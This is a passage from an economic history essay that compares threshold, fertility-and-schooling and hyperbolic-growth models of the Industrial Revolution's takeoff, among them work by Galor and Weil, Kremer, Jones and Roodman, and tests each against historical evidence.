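O’Rourke, Rahman and Taylor (2012), in *Luddites, the Industrial Revolution, and the Demographic Transition*, turn Mokyr's distinction into a threshold. Basic knowledge, B, is free for anyone to use. It grows as a by-product of having skilled people around, whether or not anyone profits from it. A firm that wants to improve a machine of quality Q must first pay for research, which costs

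c = Q^a / B^b

In the main simulation a is 1.5 and b is 2. Doubling basic knowledge therefore cuts the cost of an invention to a quarter, while doubling the quality of existing machines makes the next improvement 2.8 times as expensive. The inventor is the only seller of the new machine for one period of about 20 years, after which anyone can copy it. If V is the profit from those years, firms do research only when

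V ≥ Q^a / B^b

With the simulation's starting values, basic knowledge grows by about a third per period, which lowers the cost of research by more than 40%. As long as the cost is above V, no firm does research, and machines and income per person do not change.

The profit V rises with the total wages of the workers who would use the machine. O'Rourke and colleagues distinguish machines for unskilled workers from machines for skilled ones, so research has a separate threshold for each. Unskilled labour is more plentiful at the start, so machines for unskilled workers have the larger market, and research into them pays first. In the simulation, this research begins in the third period, about 1750, and research into machines for skilled workers begins in the sixth, about 1810. O'Rourke and colleagues set the initial stock of basic knowledge so that growth would begin after a few periods, so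 only the gap between the two dates is a result of the model.

This order helps to explain the Luddites, the skilled textile workers who broke machines from 1811 onward. The new machines let employers replace them with low-paid women and children. Galor and Weil's model has only one kind of worker, so it can't account for an industrial revolution that was bad for skilled workers.

The assumption that unskilled labour was more plentiful at the start is less secure. O'Rourke and colleagues cite a study of parish records in which only one in five English workers was unskilled before 1700, compared with almost half by 1850. The conflict between the model and these figures may be smaller than it looks, because all unskilled labour in the model comes from children, and records of occupations may well omit them. But if skilled workers were the larger market for machines in 1700, the model would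 predict that machines for them came first.

The model also describes the years before the threshold poorly. It has no land, and O'Rourke and colleagues acknowledge that its stagnant phase is not Malthusian. Nobody in the model improves any technique during that phase, whereas real farmers and craftsmen improved their methods throughout the long stagnation. Basic knowledge in the model also can't shrink, but Mokyr points out that China and the classical world both lost knowledge after periods of great creativity. If knowledge can be lost, a society may come close to the threshold and then move away from it.

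### When the market is too small

Research can also be unprofitable because too few people would buy the product. Suppose a new process costs £100 to develop and saves a shilling, a twentieth of a pound, on every hat. A hatter who will sell 500 hats loses £75 by developing it. One who will sell 5,000 gains £150. A single firm must sell 2,000 hats to break even, so a growing market helps only if firms get larger, not just more numerous.

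*The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry* (Desmet and Parente, 2009) explains how a growing market can make research profitable. Every household has an ideal version of a product, represented as a point on a circle, but will settle for a nearby version if it is cheaper. In a small market there are few versions, spaced far apart, so each seller can charge well above cost and survive on modest sales. As the market grows, new versions fill the circle, and closer competition forces sellers to cut their mark-ups. With a smaller margin on each item, they must sell more items to cover their fixed costs. Firms therefore grow until they are large enough to recover the cost of research.

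The market grows in the first place because farming improves, which allows a larger population and larger towns. Desmet and Parente's model explains why industry started to innovate, but it takes the improvement in farming as given, so it too assumes part of the progress.

Unlike an unused technology, a growing market has visible effects before the takeoff. An observer should find more kinds of goods, lower mark-ups and larger firms, even though living standards are flat. The evidence on variety fits well. English household inventories list a growing range of durable goods through the 18th century, when wages hardly rose, and one historian puts the peak of this "consumer revolution" as early as 1680-1720.

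Evidence on mark-ups and firm size is much weaker for the period before the takeoff. The only long-run study of mark-ups that Desmet and Parente found covers the United Kingdom from 1870 to 2003, so the 67% fall it shows came entirely after the takeoff. They found no firm-size figures for England before the Industrial Revolution, and their suggestion to count merchants who supplied materials to rural households as large organisations is generous. The data are better for the United States, where firms making hats, shoes and leather grew before 1860 without mechanising, as the model predicts.

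Desmet and Parente fitted their model to England before 1700 and after 1950, then compared its predictions with the years between. They report a close match for income growth, population growth and the move out of farming, which is a more demanding test than if they had fitted the model to those years too. When they varied the model's conditions, they found that the takeoff could have come several centuries later with fewer agricultural innovations, slightly worse institutions or more barriers to trade.

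Peretto (2012), in *From Smith to Schumpeter*, shows why small differences can matter so much. In this model too, firms invest in innovation only when they are large enough, and before that their size grows with population. The wait is

T = ln(x_T / x_0) / (γ m)

where x_0 is the initial size of a firm, x_T is the size at which innovation pays, m is the growth rate of population, and γ is labour's share of the income that labour and land receive. Peretto's example has firms at half the necessary size, population growth of 0.1% a year and γ of 0.8. The takeoff then comes after 875 years, during which population grows by a factor of 2.4. If the necessary size were just 10% larger, the formula would add about 120 years. With population growth of 0.3% a year, the whole wait would be only about 290 years. Someone who knew the model to be true but could measure firms only to within 10% would still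 be unable to say in which century growth would begin.

Income per person can rise before Peretto's threshold, because larger firms spread their fixed costs over more output. He calls this Smithian growth, after Adam Smith, who attributed prosperity to the extent of the market. This growth cannot sustain itself, because in his model each further increase in firm size brings a smaller gain, while a growing population keeps reducing the land available per person. Growth in income per person therefore slows as the takeoff approaches, and anyone extrapolating the trend would expect growth to stop.

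Kelly (1997) shows in *The dynamics of Smithian growth* that markets can merge suddenly as people build roads and canals, rather than growing smoothly with population. Once the density of these links passes a critical level, isolated local markets begin to fuse into one large market and growth accelerates. Kelly applies this to China under the Sung dynasty (960-1279), whose commercial boom did not turn into lasting growth. Passing the transport threshold enlarges the market, but innovation may need a still larger one.

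An economy that passes one of Peretto's thresholds may not pass the next. In his model, new firms innovate by creating new products, and existing firms innovate by improving quality. If new products become profitable first, entrants divide the market among themselves, and firms may settle at a size too small for investment in quality ever to be profitable. If improving quality becomes profitable first, no entrants take market share from existing firms, which keep growing until new products become profitable too. Once both kinds of innovation are under way, growth in income per person settles at a constant rate, so Peretto describes the whole path of income as S-shaped.

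Someone living before the takeoff would have had different things to measure in each of these models:

| Model | Latent variable | Threshold condition | Visible beforehand | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Prescott | Productivity of the unused factory technology | Factory productivity exceeds the break-even level set by wages and the rental of capital | Nothing in output, wages or rents; perhaps land prices shortly before | Labour and capital leave farming, and income per person grows |
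| O’Rourke and colleagues | Basic knowledge | Profit from a better machine covers the cost of research | More discoveries and cheaper research, with no change in output | Firms improve machines for unskilled workers, later also for skilled workers |
| Desmet and Parente | Size of the urban market | A firm sells enough to recover the cost of a better process | More kinds of goods, lower mark-ups, larger firms | Production costs fall, living standards rise and workers move to industry |
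| Peretto | Firm size, which grows with population | A firm is large enough for new products or better quality to pay | Larger firms, and gains in income that fade | Growth speeds up and, once both kinds of innovation pay, settles at a constant rate |

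## Whether falling fertility and schooling drove the takeoff

Unlike the profitability of factories, the end of stagnation in Galor and Weil's model depends on parents starting to educate their children. Records of schooling and births can therefore test the model.

The claim has three steps. Faster technological change raised the return to education. Parents responded by having fewer children and educating each of them more. Lower fertility then stopped population growth from absorbing the gains, so growth in output became growth in income per person. Galor adds that smaller families also helped by allowing better schooling and by temporarily raising the share of people of working age.

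### The order of events in England

Galor and Weil report that average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in England and Wales in 1801-1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852-1856 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897-1906. Births per woman of childbearing age fell by 29% between the 1870s and the first decade of the 20th century. The number of children the average woman would have over her lifetime fell from 4.94 at 1875 birth rates to 2.4 at 1920 rates.

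Public enrolment figures make the expansion of schooling look more sudden than it was. The share of children aged 5-14 in public primary schools rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900. At the 1855-1870 rates, children born in 1852-1856 would have had only 1 to 2.5 years of schooling, but they had 5.2, so they must have got most of it outside public primary schools. Part of the later rise in enrolment therefore came from children who would otherwise have been schooled elsewhere.

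The objection is that England industrialised before it had mass schooling, and while its families were growing larger. About 65% of men were literate throughout the first phase of the Industrial Revolution, which Galor dates to 1760-1830. Investment nearly doubled over those years, from 6% of output to 11.7%, while the state spent almost nothing on teaching the poor. In 1841, only 4.9% of male workers and 2.2% of female workers had jobs that strictly required literacy. The historian Michael Sanderson suggests that many of the new occupations needed less education than the old ones. Women also married younger, and the average woman went from having about 1 daughter who survived to childbearing age in 1740 to about 1.5 in 1870.

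Prussia strengthens the objection. *The Trade-off between Fertility and Education* (Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann, 2010; Sascha Becker, not the Gary Becker of the 1990 model) reports that 58% of Prussian children aged 6-14 attended primary school in 1816 and 80% in 1849. England still industrialised first, and Prussian birth rates did not start to fall until the 1880s. Mass schooling was therefore neither necessary to start industrialisation nor enough to bring fertility down.

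But national averages may hide an earlier change. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Malthus to modernity*, date the start of modern growth in England to about 1780, a century before any visible attempt to limit births, though they also find that fertility in the middle and upper classes fell significantly during the Industrial Revolution. If these families supplied most of the engineers and manufacturers, their choices could have mattered long before the average family shrank. However, the same two researchers later found no sign that couples who married in 1780-1879 were aiming at a particular family size, which makes it doubtful that parents in the early decline were deliberately having fewer children in order to school them better.

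### The reply that skills mattered later

Galor answers that the Industrial Revolution had two phases. In the first, which lasted until about 1830, investment in machines and buildings drove growth, and workers learned what they needed on the job. In the second, technology increasingly required people who could read, calculate and draw. Demand for these workers led to more schooling, which led to smaller families.

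His best evidence is how employers behaved. From the 1850s, job advertisements increasingly asked for literacy. British manufacturers had won most of the prizes at the exhibition of 1851, but at the Paris Exhibition of 1867 they dominated only 10 of 90 classes, and one juror blamed Britain's lack of industrial education. Industrialists lobbied for public schools. Parliament passed the Education Act in 1870 and made schooling compulsory in 1880. Working-class voters did not become the majority in most counties until 1884, so their votes cannot explain these reforms. This is good evidence that employers wanted educated workers, but it doesn't show how much schooling raised output.

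Evidence on wages is less favourable. If employers were competing for skilled workers, skilled workers' pay should have risen relative to other workers' pay, but Galor acknowledges that the scarce data show no marked rise in Europe over the 19th century. He argues that public education held skilled workers' pay down by increasing their supply at the same time.

That is possible, but it weakens the argument about parents, who could see what skilled workers earned but not what those workers would have earned with fewer schools. If the reward for skill hardly changed, parents probably sent their children to school because it had become cheaper or compulsory. Technology would then have increased schooling through employers and Parliament, not through the calculation parents make in the model. Compulsory schooling could also have reduced fertility directly, since a child in school brings home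 no wages.

In his reply, Galor concedes that mass schooling did not trigger the takeoff. Galor and Weil also place the demographic transition after the Industrial Revolution. The remaining claim is that schooling and smaller families turned the acceleration into lasting growth. *Fertility Versus Productivity*, by Foreman-Peck and Zhou (2020), gives a similar two-part explanation. In their quantitative model of England, population disasters after the Black Death triggered the escape from the Malthusian trap, and rising human capital later helped to reduce family size.

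The concession is awkward for Galor and Weil's model, in which the threshold is the point at which parents start to educate their children. In England, two-thirds of men could already read before the takeoff, and that share did not rise during it. Either the economy had crossed some other threshold first, or technology was speeding up long before this one, as it does in Lagerlöf's simulation. In both cases, an observer who waited for schooling to expand or fertility to fall would have noticed the takeoff decades late.

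### What smaller families added to income

Falling fertility cannot explain the first rise in Western Europe's income growth. When income growth took off after 1820, population growth rose too, from 0.26% a year to about 0.7%. Falling fertility could only have contributed to the later rise in income growth, from 0.95% a year in 1820-1870 to about 2% in the 20th century.

The fall in fertility seems to have made only a modest direct contribution to the rise in income growth. Galor's figures show population growth in Western Europe falling from 0.77% a year in 1870-1913 to 0.42% in 1913-1950. If output had grown just as fast with fewer people, this would have added 0.35 percentage points to income growth, about a third of the rise. But fewer people also produce less. In Galor and Weil's production function, if labour's share is 60%, the gain is only 0.14 points. These estimates leave out the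 effect of better schooling on technology. They also assume that population growth would otherwise have stayed at 0.77%, whereas on the Malthusian account it would have kept rising with income.

Latin America shows that income can grow quickly during a population boom. From 1950 to 1973, income per person there grew by 2.52% a year while population grew by 2.73%, both the highest rates Galor reports for the region in any period. Population growth started to decline only in the 1970s. Latin American countries could import technology that others had developed, so 19th-century Europe might not have been able to combine fast income growth with a population boom. Still, falling fertility is not a general requirement for fast growth.

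### France, where fertility fell first

In France, fertility fell before industry grew. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc 2023) dates the start of the decline to before the Revolution of 1789, more than a century earlier than in any other country. Blanc's *570 million Frenchmen* describes 18th-century France as mostly poor, rural and illiterate, with half of all children dying before age five. Neither industrial demand for skills nor low child mortality can explain why people there started having fewer children.

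France is also a test of how lower fertility affects incomes. French real wages did not rise strongly until after 1860, about a century after fertility began to fall. If smaller families were enough to turn slow technological progress into rising living standards, France should have pulled ahead of England, but it did not.

Blanc attributes the French fertility decline to secularisation. He used crowdsourced family trees to reconstruct fertility from before the Revolution and compared regions. Those with more clergy, which he takes as a sign of stronger religious feeling, had more children. Big Think quotes his conclusion that literacy, population density and urbanisation had no large effect on when the decline began. The regional pattern doesn't prove that people had fewer children because they lost their faith, since something else might have changed both. But the lack of any clear link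 with literacy is direct evidence against the idea that French parents had fewer children so they could give each one more schooling.

Galor calls the timing of the French decline an anomaly and points out that French fertility fell again after 1865, at about the same time as in neighbouring countries. An explanation based on skills may therefore still hold for the later decline, but skills would not be the only reason a society can start to limit births.

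The Princeton European Fertility Project, a study of most of Western Europe carried out in the 1960s and 1970s, gave a cultural explanation. It concluded that fertility fell as new moral norms and methods of birth control spread. Later studies criticised the project for neglecting economic causes. The economist Romain Wacziarg combines the two kinds of explanation. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, he thinks economic reasons for having fewer children take effect once contraception is socially acceptable. He speculates that this happened first in France, perhaps because of Enlightenment ideas, hostility to the Church and the libertine novels of the period.

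The timing of the decline helps to choose between these explanations. Galor rejects falling mortality as the cause because English death rates started to fall about 140 years before birth rates did. He also rejects Gary Becker's theory that parents have fewer children as their incomes rise. Fertility began to fall in England, Germany, Sweden and Finland all in the 1870s, although income per person in Finland was only 36% of the English level.

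That is a good argument against Becker, but it also counts against Galor. Finland was much less industrialised than England, so its demand for skilled workers should have grown later. A change in norms could have reached both countries at about the same time. But the declines were less simultaneous than Galor suggests. By his own figures, fertility had fallen by 10% in Belgium by 1881 and in England and Wales by 1892, but in Finland only by 1912 and in Ireland by 1922. An explanation based on industry fits these later dates better than the 1870s.

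### Did parents exchange numbers for schooling?

Even where schooling rose as fertility fell, one may not have caused the other. Richer parents might have fewer children and also value education more. Researchers therefore look for differences in schooling or family size that parents did not choose.

Sascha Becker and colleagues did this for 334 Prussian counties in 1849, a generation before German fertility began to fall. School enrolment ranged from 33% to 99%, and there were on average 64 young children per 100 women of childbearing age. To isolate the effect of schooling, they used two influences on it that should not affect fertility directly. Counties with many large estates had less schooling, because the landowners had little use for educated labourers. Counties close to Wittenberg had more, because Martin Luther had preached there that every Christian should be able to read the Bible.

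In a simple comparison, 10 percentage points more enrolment went with 1.8 fewer children per 100 women. When the researchers used only the variation in enrolment due to estates and distance, it was about 5 fewer. They also tested whether fertility affected enrolment, using the fact that women marry less, or later, where men are scarce. One more child per 10 women lowered enrolment by about 12 percentage points.

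These are large effects, but they depend on the assumption that estates and distance influenced fertility only through schooling. Large estates might also have affected how early labourers married or how much work they had for children. The change over time is another reason for caution. Enrolment rose by 22 points between 1816 and 1849, which by the larger estimate should have reduced the number of children per 100 women by 11. The number fell by only 3, from 67 to 64, and the researchers attribute that fall to short-term fluctuations, such as the low birth rates after the food shortages of 1845-1847. Rising incomes may have hidden part of the effect, but schooling clearly spread without a noticeable fall in fertility.

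The same study also tests whether early schooling predicts the later transition. For every additional 10 percentage points of enrolment in 1849, the fertility of married women fell by an extra 1.3% between 1890 and 1905. At that rate, the difference between the counties with the lowest and highest enrolment would be less than 9%. Early schooling therefore helps to explain why fertility fell faster in some counties than in others, but not why it fell nearly everywhere.

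Klemp and Weisdorf (2018), in *Fecundity, Fertility and the Formation of Human Capital*, used church records from 26 English parishes to measure the time between a couple's wedding and their first birth. Some couples take longer to conceive for biological reasons, and they end up with fewer children. The delay was unrelated to the parents' observed social position, so it works much like a lottery for family size. The sample consists of 1,517 people born between 1596 and 1843. The study counted them as literate if they signed their marriage certificate instead of leaving a mark.

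A delay of two years meant one fewer surviving sibling. It raised a child's chance of being literate by 7.3 percentage points and of having a skilled occupation by 7.9 points. In higher-ranking families, longer delays brought no such benefit, presumably because these families could afford to educate all their children.

*The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780-1880*, by Clark and Cummins (2016), finds that family size had almost no effect on children's outcomes. They traced 10,000 men with rare surnames who married in 1780-1879, and their 59,000 children. An additional sibling reduced the chance of a skilled occupation by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. When they applied Klemp and Weisdorf's method to their own data, the estimate was 0.8 points, about a tenth of what Klemp and Weisdorf had found. Health and education also hardly depended on family size, in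 rich or poor families.

The two English studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Klemp and Weisdorf had only 652 cases in which they knew whether the person was skilled, so their estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. Clark and Cummins's result lies just inside that estimate's 99% confidence interval. Clark and Cummins had more than ten times as many cases, so their estimate for occupations is more reliable. But their study covers later marriages, and its sample contains unusually many very rich and very poor families. The effect on literacy before 1780 could still have been as large as Klemp and Weisdorf found.

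Supporters of the trade-off could also answer that parents who have one more child than they wanted can leave each child less money instead of cutting back on schooling. Clark and Cummins found that children from large families died poorer, but only if there had been wealth to inherit. Poor families had nothing to leave, so this answer does not explain why their children's education did not suffer.

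Clark and Cummins also conclude that nearly all the variation in family size was outside the parents' control. If so, English couples before 1880 were not yet making the choice central to Galor and Weil's model, except perhaps by deciding when to marry. Literacy supports the same conclusion, because England became literate before its families shrank. Nearly all English men could read by the end of the 19th century, and those who married around then were mostly born in the 1870s, when fertility was at its peak.

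Studies of siblings test whether an extra child harms the others. Galor and Weil's model also depends on the reverse effect, that a higher return to schooling leads parents to have fewer children. The most direct evidence comes from the American South around 1910, where a public health campaign eliminated hookworm, a parasite that made it harder for children to benefit from school. As Sascha Becker and colleagues describe it, Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that school attendance and literacy rose and fertility fell. Hookworm was rare among adults and seldom killed, so higher adult earnings and better survival are unlikely explanations. The result is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a society where many couples were already limiting births.

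### Families that invest more in their children

Galor and Omer Moav proposed a different latent variable in 2002: the share of families inclined to invest in their children. In their model, parents maximise

(1−γ) ln c + γ (ln n + β ln h)

where c is consumption, n is the number of children, h is each child's human capital and γ is the weight parents give to children. The new element is β, the importance of each child's human capital relative to the number of children. It differs between families, and children inherit it from their parents, biologically or by upbringing. In the notation used earlier for Galor and Weil's model, parents start to educate their children when

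hₑ(0, g) / h(0, g) > 1/(βτ)

so a family with a β of 2 needs only half the return that a family with a β of 1 does. Some families therefore invest in their children long before the rest.

Families that value education spend more time on each child, but they can still have more children than other families. Their children earn more as adults, and in a Malthusian economy higher earnings allow more children. Suppose an ordinary adult working full time can produce 1 unit of output, needs 0.85 to survive, and spends the remaining 15% of the time on one uneducated child. Parents who value education spend 10% more time on each child, or 16.5% of their time, which raises the child's later earnings by 5%. An adult with these earnings needs to work only 81% of the time to survive, and the remaining 19% is enough to raise 1.15 children. With these invented numbers, families that value education would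 go from 1% of the population to half of it in 32 generations, or about 800 years.

As the share of families that value education rises, technology improves faster. Eventually the return to schooling is high enough that other families invest in it too, and stagnation ends. Income per person would show little sign of this build-up before the takeoff, because population growth absorbs most of the gain. After the takeoff, the reproductive advantage of families that value education reverses. Once everybody is well above subsistence and spends, say, 22.5% of their time on children, ordinary families have 1.5 children per adult and those that value education have 1.36.

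The theory needs evidence that parents pass on the inclination to invest, that investing families left more descendants before the takeoff, and that they left fewer afterwards. Some evidence supports the second claim. A study by Gregory Clark that Galor cites found that English households with higher incomes and literacy had more surviving children in the early 17th century. In *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp (2014) examined genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec between the 16th and 18th centuries, and found that people with moderate fertility had the most descendants in the long run. But settlers in Quebec had far more land than European peasants, so their conditions differed from those in the model. The records also indicate only how easily couples conceived and don't measure how much they valued education.

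Clark and Cummins's results are also a problem for this theory. They point out that differences in β could hide the trade-off in a simple comparison, because the families that invest most also have many children. Random differences in family size should still reveal it, but in their English data these differences had almost no effect on education. Nobody has measured how common a high β was in 1500 or 1750, so even someone who accepted the theory could not have used it to tell how close the takeoff was.

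### Longer lives

In a 2005 model by Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde, education spreads because people live longer. Suppose, for example, that training takes five years and raises yearly earnings by 20%. Someone with 25 working years ahead would earn the equivalent of 24 years' ordinary pay with training and 25 without it. Someone with 35 working years ahead would earn the equivalent of 36 years' pay with training and 35 without it. Training raises total earnings only for people with more than 30 working years ahead.

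People in Cervellati and Sunde's model differ in ability, so training becomes worthwhile for some sooner than for others. A better-educated generation improves technology and helps the next one live longer, which makes training worthwhile for more people. While lives are short, this feedback is too weak to develop the economy much. But technology slowly raises the return to skill until the equilibrium with little education disappears, and education, life expectancy and income then rise together. This model thus also has a vanishing equilibrium, but its disappearance does not depend on parents having fewer children, so the English evidence against the quantity-quality trade-off does not affect the argument.

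English life expectancy only partly fits the model. According to Galor's figures, it fell from 42 years in 1580 to 28 in 1740, then recovered to 41 by 1830. It was still about 41 in the 1870s, and reached 50 in 1906. The later rise came with mass schooling, as the model predicts. But literacy stayed flat for decades during the recovery after 1740, and similar life expectancy in the 16th century had not led to a takeoff. Cervellati and Sunde could reply that technology was less advanced in 1580, so people with the same life expectancy had less reason to train. Life expectancy at birth is also a poor measure here, because it mostly reflects how many infants die, whereas the decision to train depends on how long a teenager can expect to live.

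In Prussia, Sascha Becker and colleagues found higher enrolment in counties with higher life expectancy at birth. That agrees with the model, although richer counties could have had both. Their estimate of how schooling affects fertility hardly changed when they took life expectancy into account, so longer lives do not explain that link. A better test of Cervellati and Sunde's model would be the disappearance of a disease that, unlike hookworm, kills adults without affecting how well children learn. If schooling then rose and wages had not changed, longer lives would be the likely reason.

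## Acceleration without a threshold: the hyperbolic alternative

Galor and Weil treat stagnation as a stable state that disappeared, and Hansen and Prescott treat it as the period before factories became profitable. In a rival account, growth sped up throughout history according to one rule, with no turning point, and the long apparent stagnation was the slow early part of the curve.

### More people, more ideas, more people

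Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives such a curve from two assumptions. One is Malthus's, that population rises until income per person is back at its usual level. The other is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An invention costs the same whether ten people or ten million use it. A population twice as large therefore makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. In symbols,

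growth rate of A = g p

where A is technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person. Output is A p^α on a fixed amount of land, so income per person stays constant only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of p = g p / (1−α)

so population grows at a rate proportional to its own size. Under exponential growth the rate is constant and every doubling takes equally long. Here a population that has doubled also grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

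Suppose the first doubling takes 4,000 years:

| Year | Size | Years to the next doubling | Growth rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.0125 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.025 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 7,000 | 8 | 500 | 0.1 |
| 7,500 | 16 | 250 | 0.2 |
| 7,750 | 32 | 125 | 0.4 |
| 7,875 | 64 | 62.5 | 0.8 |

The quantity takes 7,000 years to grow eightfold and only 875 more to grow eightfold again, though the same rule governs its growth throughout. On a chart tall enough to show the last row, the first 6,000 years would lie close to the bottom edge, and most people would put a "takeoff" somewhere after year 7,000.

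With each further row, the sum of the doubling times in the table gets closer to 8,000 years, but it never exceeds that. Size would therefore become infinite in year 8,000, which is what makes this growth hyperbolic. If k stands for g/(1−α) and T for the date of infinity, the formula for the curve is

p = 1 / (k (T − t))

The growth rate at any time t is then 1/(T − t). At 0.1% a year there are 1,000 years left, and at 1% there are 100. Someone who knew the rule held could calculate the date from the current growth rate, which would be impossible in Hansen and Prescott's economy.

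In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a date like this can't be a forecast. It shows that population must stop following the curve before then, but not how that will happen.

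### How falling fertility broke the pattern

The link from technology to population failed. The simple version of Kremer's model assumes that population adjusts to technology at once. In his fuller version, population growth depends on income, so faster growth requires slightly higher incomes. Income therefore rises slowly as technology accelerates. But population can only grow so fast. Once technology improves too quickly for even the maximum rate of population growth to absorb the gains, income rises rapidly. Kremer assumes that people above a certain income have fewer children.

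Income per person thus takes off when technology improves faster than population can grow. This is a threshold of a sort, but it affects only how the gains are split between population growth and higher incomes. Technology keeps accelerating by the same rule for a while. In Kremer's figures, world population growth peaked at 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied that population would become infinite in about 50 years. Growth had slowed to 1.8% in the 1980s, although there were nearly one and a half billion more people than in 1960.

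### How well the rule fits

Kremer tested the rule on population estimates that begin a million years ago. In his basic regression, each additional billion people adds 0.52 percentage points to annual population growth, and growth is practically zero when population is near zero. The regression accounts for 92% of the variation in growth across 37 periods.

The fit is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all the variation comes from recent centuries. By this line, the 7 million people alive in 4000 BC should have increased by 0.004% a year. Kremer's table has 0.07%, about 19 times as much. Between 1000 and 200 BC, population grew by almost 0.14% a year, but in the first eight centuries AD it never grew by more than 0.06%, although there were more people. Kremer points out that random errors in the data would make small populations appear to grow too fast, but such errors can hardly explain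 an excess that lasts from 5000 BC to 200 BC.

A weaker version of the rule fits the early data better. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, and land's share of output is one-third, Kremer finds that the population growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3). Each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last one instead of half as long. The doubling times still add up to a finite number, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

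This also answers a doubt about Galor and Weil's model. Charles Jones has argued that technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of population, not its size. Kremer shows that Jones's research equation still produces acceleration in a Malthusian economy, because better technology makes population grow faster there.

Technology might also have accelerated by itself, with population growing in response. Kremer calculates that a doubling of technology would then have made it grow about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but no such acceleration followed. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact, technology advanced faster in those with more land, and therefore more people at the start. This is evidence that larger populations speed up technological change, though larger territories also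 have more kinds of crops and animals to start from.

### Paying the inventors

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, put this feedback into a full model of the world economy since 25,000 BC, in which people choose how many children to have. (The journal version followed in 2001.) The number of new ideas in each period is

ΔA = δ R^λ A^φ

where R is the number of people doing research, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. Jones sets λ at 3/4, because inventors sometimes duplicate each other's work, and φ at 1/2, so that old ideas help to produce new ones. Society pays a share π of its output to inventors, and the same share of workers then does research.

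For living standards to take off, the feedback from ideas must be stronger than the drag from limited land. With Jones's parameters, this requires λ/(1−φ), which is 1.5, to exceed land's share of output, which is one-third. If it did not, technology would improve forever and population would grow without limit, but people would stay poor. Whether a takeoff ever comes therefore depends on the fixed strength of the feedback, not on a variable reaching a critical value.

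With a constant π, the model reproduces millennia of near-stagnation and then a steep rise, but it overstates population throughout. Jones therefore chose π for each period so that population matched Kremer's figures exactly. Where even a π of zero gave too many people, he temporarily lowered productivity, as war or plague might have done. In this simulation, the world produced 110,000 times as many ideas per year in the 20th century as in the first period, from 25,000 to 10,000 BC. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help from earlier ideas for a factor of 4, and the larger share paid to inventors for a factor of 245.

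Jones concluded that this share, π, was the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth, though Jones (2000) qualified the claim with "arguably". The caution is justified because the historical values of π are chosen to make the model fit rather than measured, so they also pick up the effects of printing, schooling and experimental science. Most of the increase comes late, from 0.4% of output in the 19th century to an assumed 5% in the 20th. That may help explain why growth was so fast in the 20th century, but Britain's growth had begun long before.

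Jones also simulated a world in which π stayed at its 19th-century value. An industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later. So in this model a takeoff is inevitable, but its date depends on institutions. The main simulation also gets recent dates wrong, with population growth peaking in 2025 instead of the 1960s. Population eventually levels off at more than 25 billion.

### Adding chance

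David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added chance to the curve. In Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the growth rate of world output, y, is roughly

s y^B + δ + random shocks

where s and δ are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, it follows Kremer's simple rule, and any B above 0 can produce infinite output at a finite date. The shocks feed into later growth, so a plague that delays one invention delays everything that would have followed from it.

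Roodman fits the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and finds a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's prediction from the previous observation, which is a close fit for data spanning 12,000 years. In the fitted model, an explosion is almost certain, with a median date of 2047.

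Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and might either accelerate sharply or collapse. He adds that when all inputs, including technology, depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs in a standard growth model unless one assumes it.

But the leading economy has grown steadily. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. The world economy has also recently grown more slowly than the curve implies. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. With a B of 0.55, growth at that rate would imply that output reaches infinity about 50 years after 2019, well beyond Roodman's median.

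For the Industrial Revolution, the model's error is in the other direction. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it predicted less output in 1820 than there actually was, with a p-value of about 0.1. This is mild evidence against a single smooth process, and Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

One of Roodman's simulations without randomness also includes a poverty trap, as the trap models do. He started two economies almost identically, with most inputs about 0.3% lower in one of them. The better-endowed economy barely grows for a long time and then explodes around 1800, a date he chose. The other never escapes poverty, because its inputs wear out faster than people replace them. So an accelerating economy can have a tipping point, but at the start of its history instead of just before the takeoff.

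### A series of exponential modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that growth had sped up in a few large steps. As Roodman describes it, Hanson's model adds together several exponentially growing parts, for toolmaking, farming and industry. All of them exist from the beginning, but the faster-growing parts start smaller, so each takes over in turn.

Suppose an old sector doubles every 1,000 years and a new one every 20, and the new one begins at a millionth of the old one's size. The new sector catches up in about 400 years. Annual growth in total output is 0.07% two centuries before the sectors are equal, 0.18% one century before, 1.8% when they are equal, and 3.4% one century after. No rule changes and no equilibrium disappears, yet total output gives little warning until the last century or so. Separate statistics for the new sector would have shown its fast growth from the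 start.

Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, makes a similar point about real economies in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argues that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

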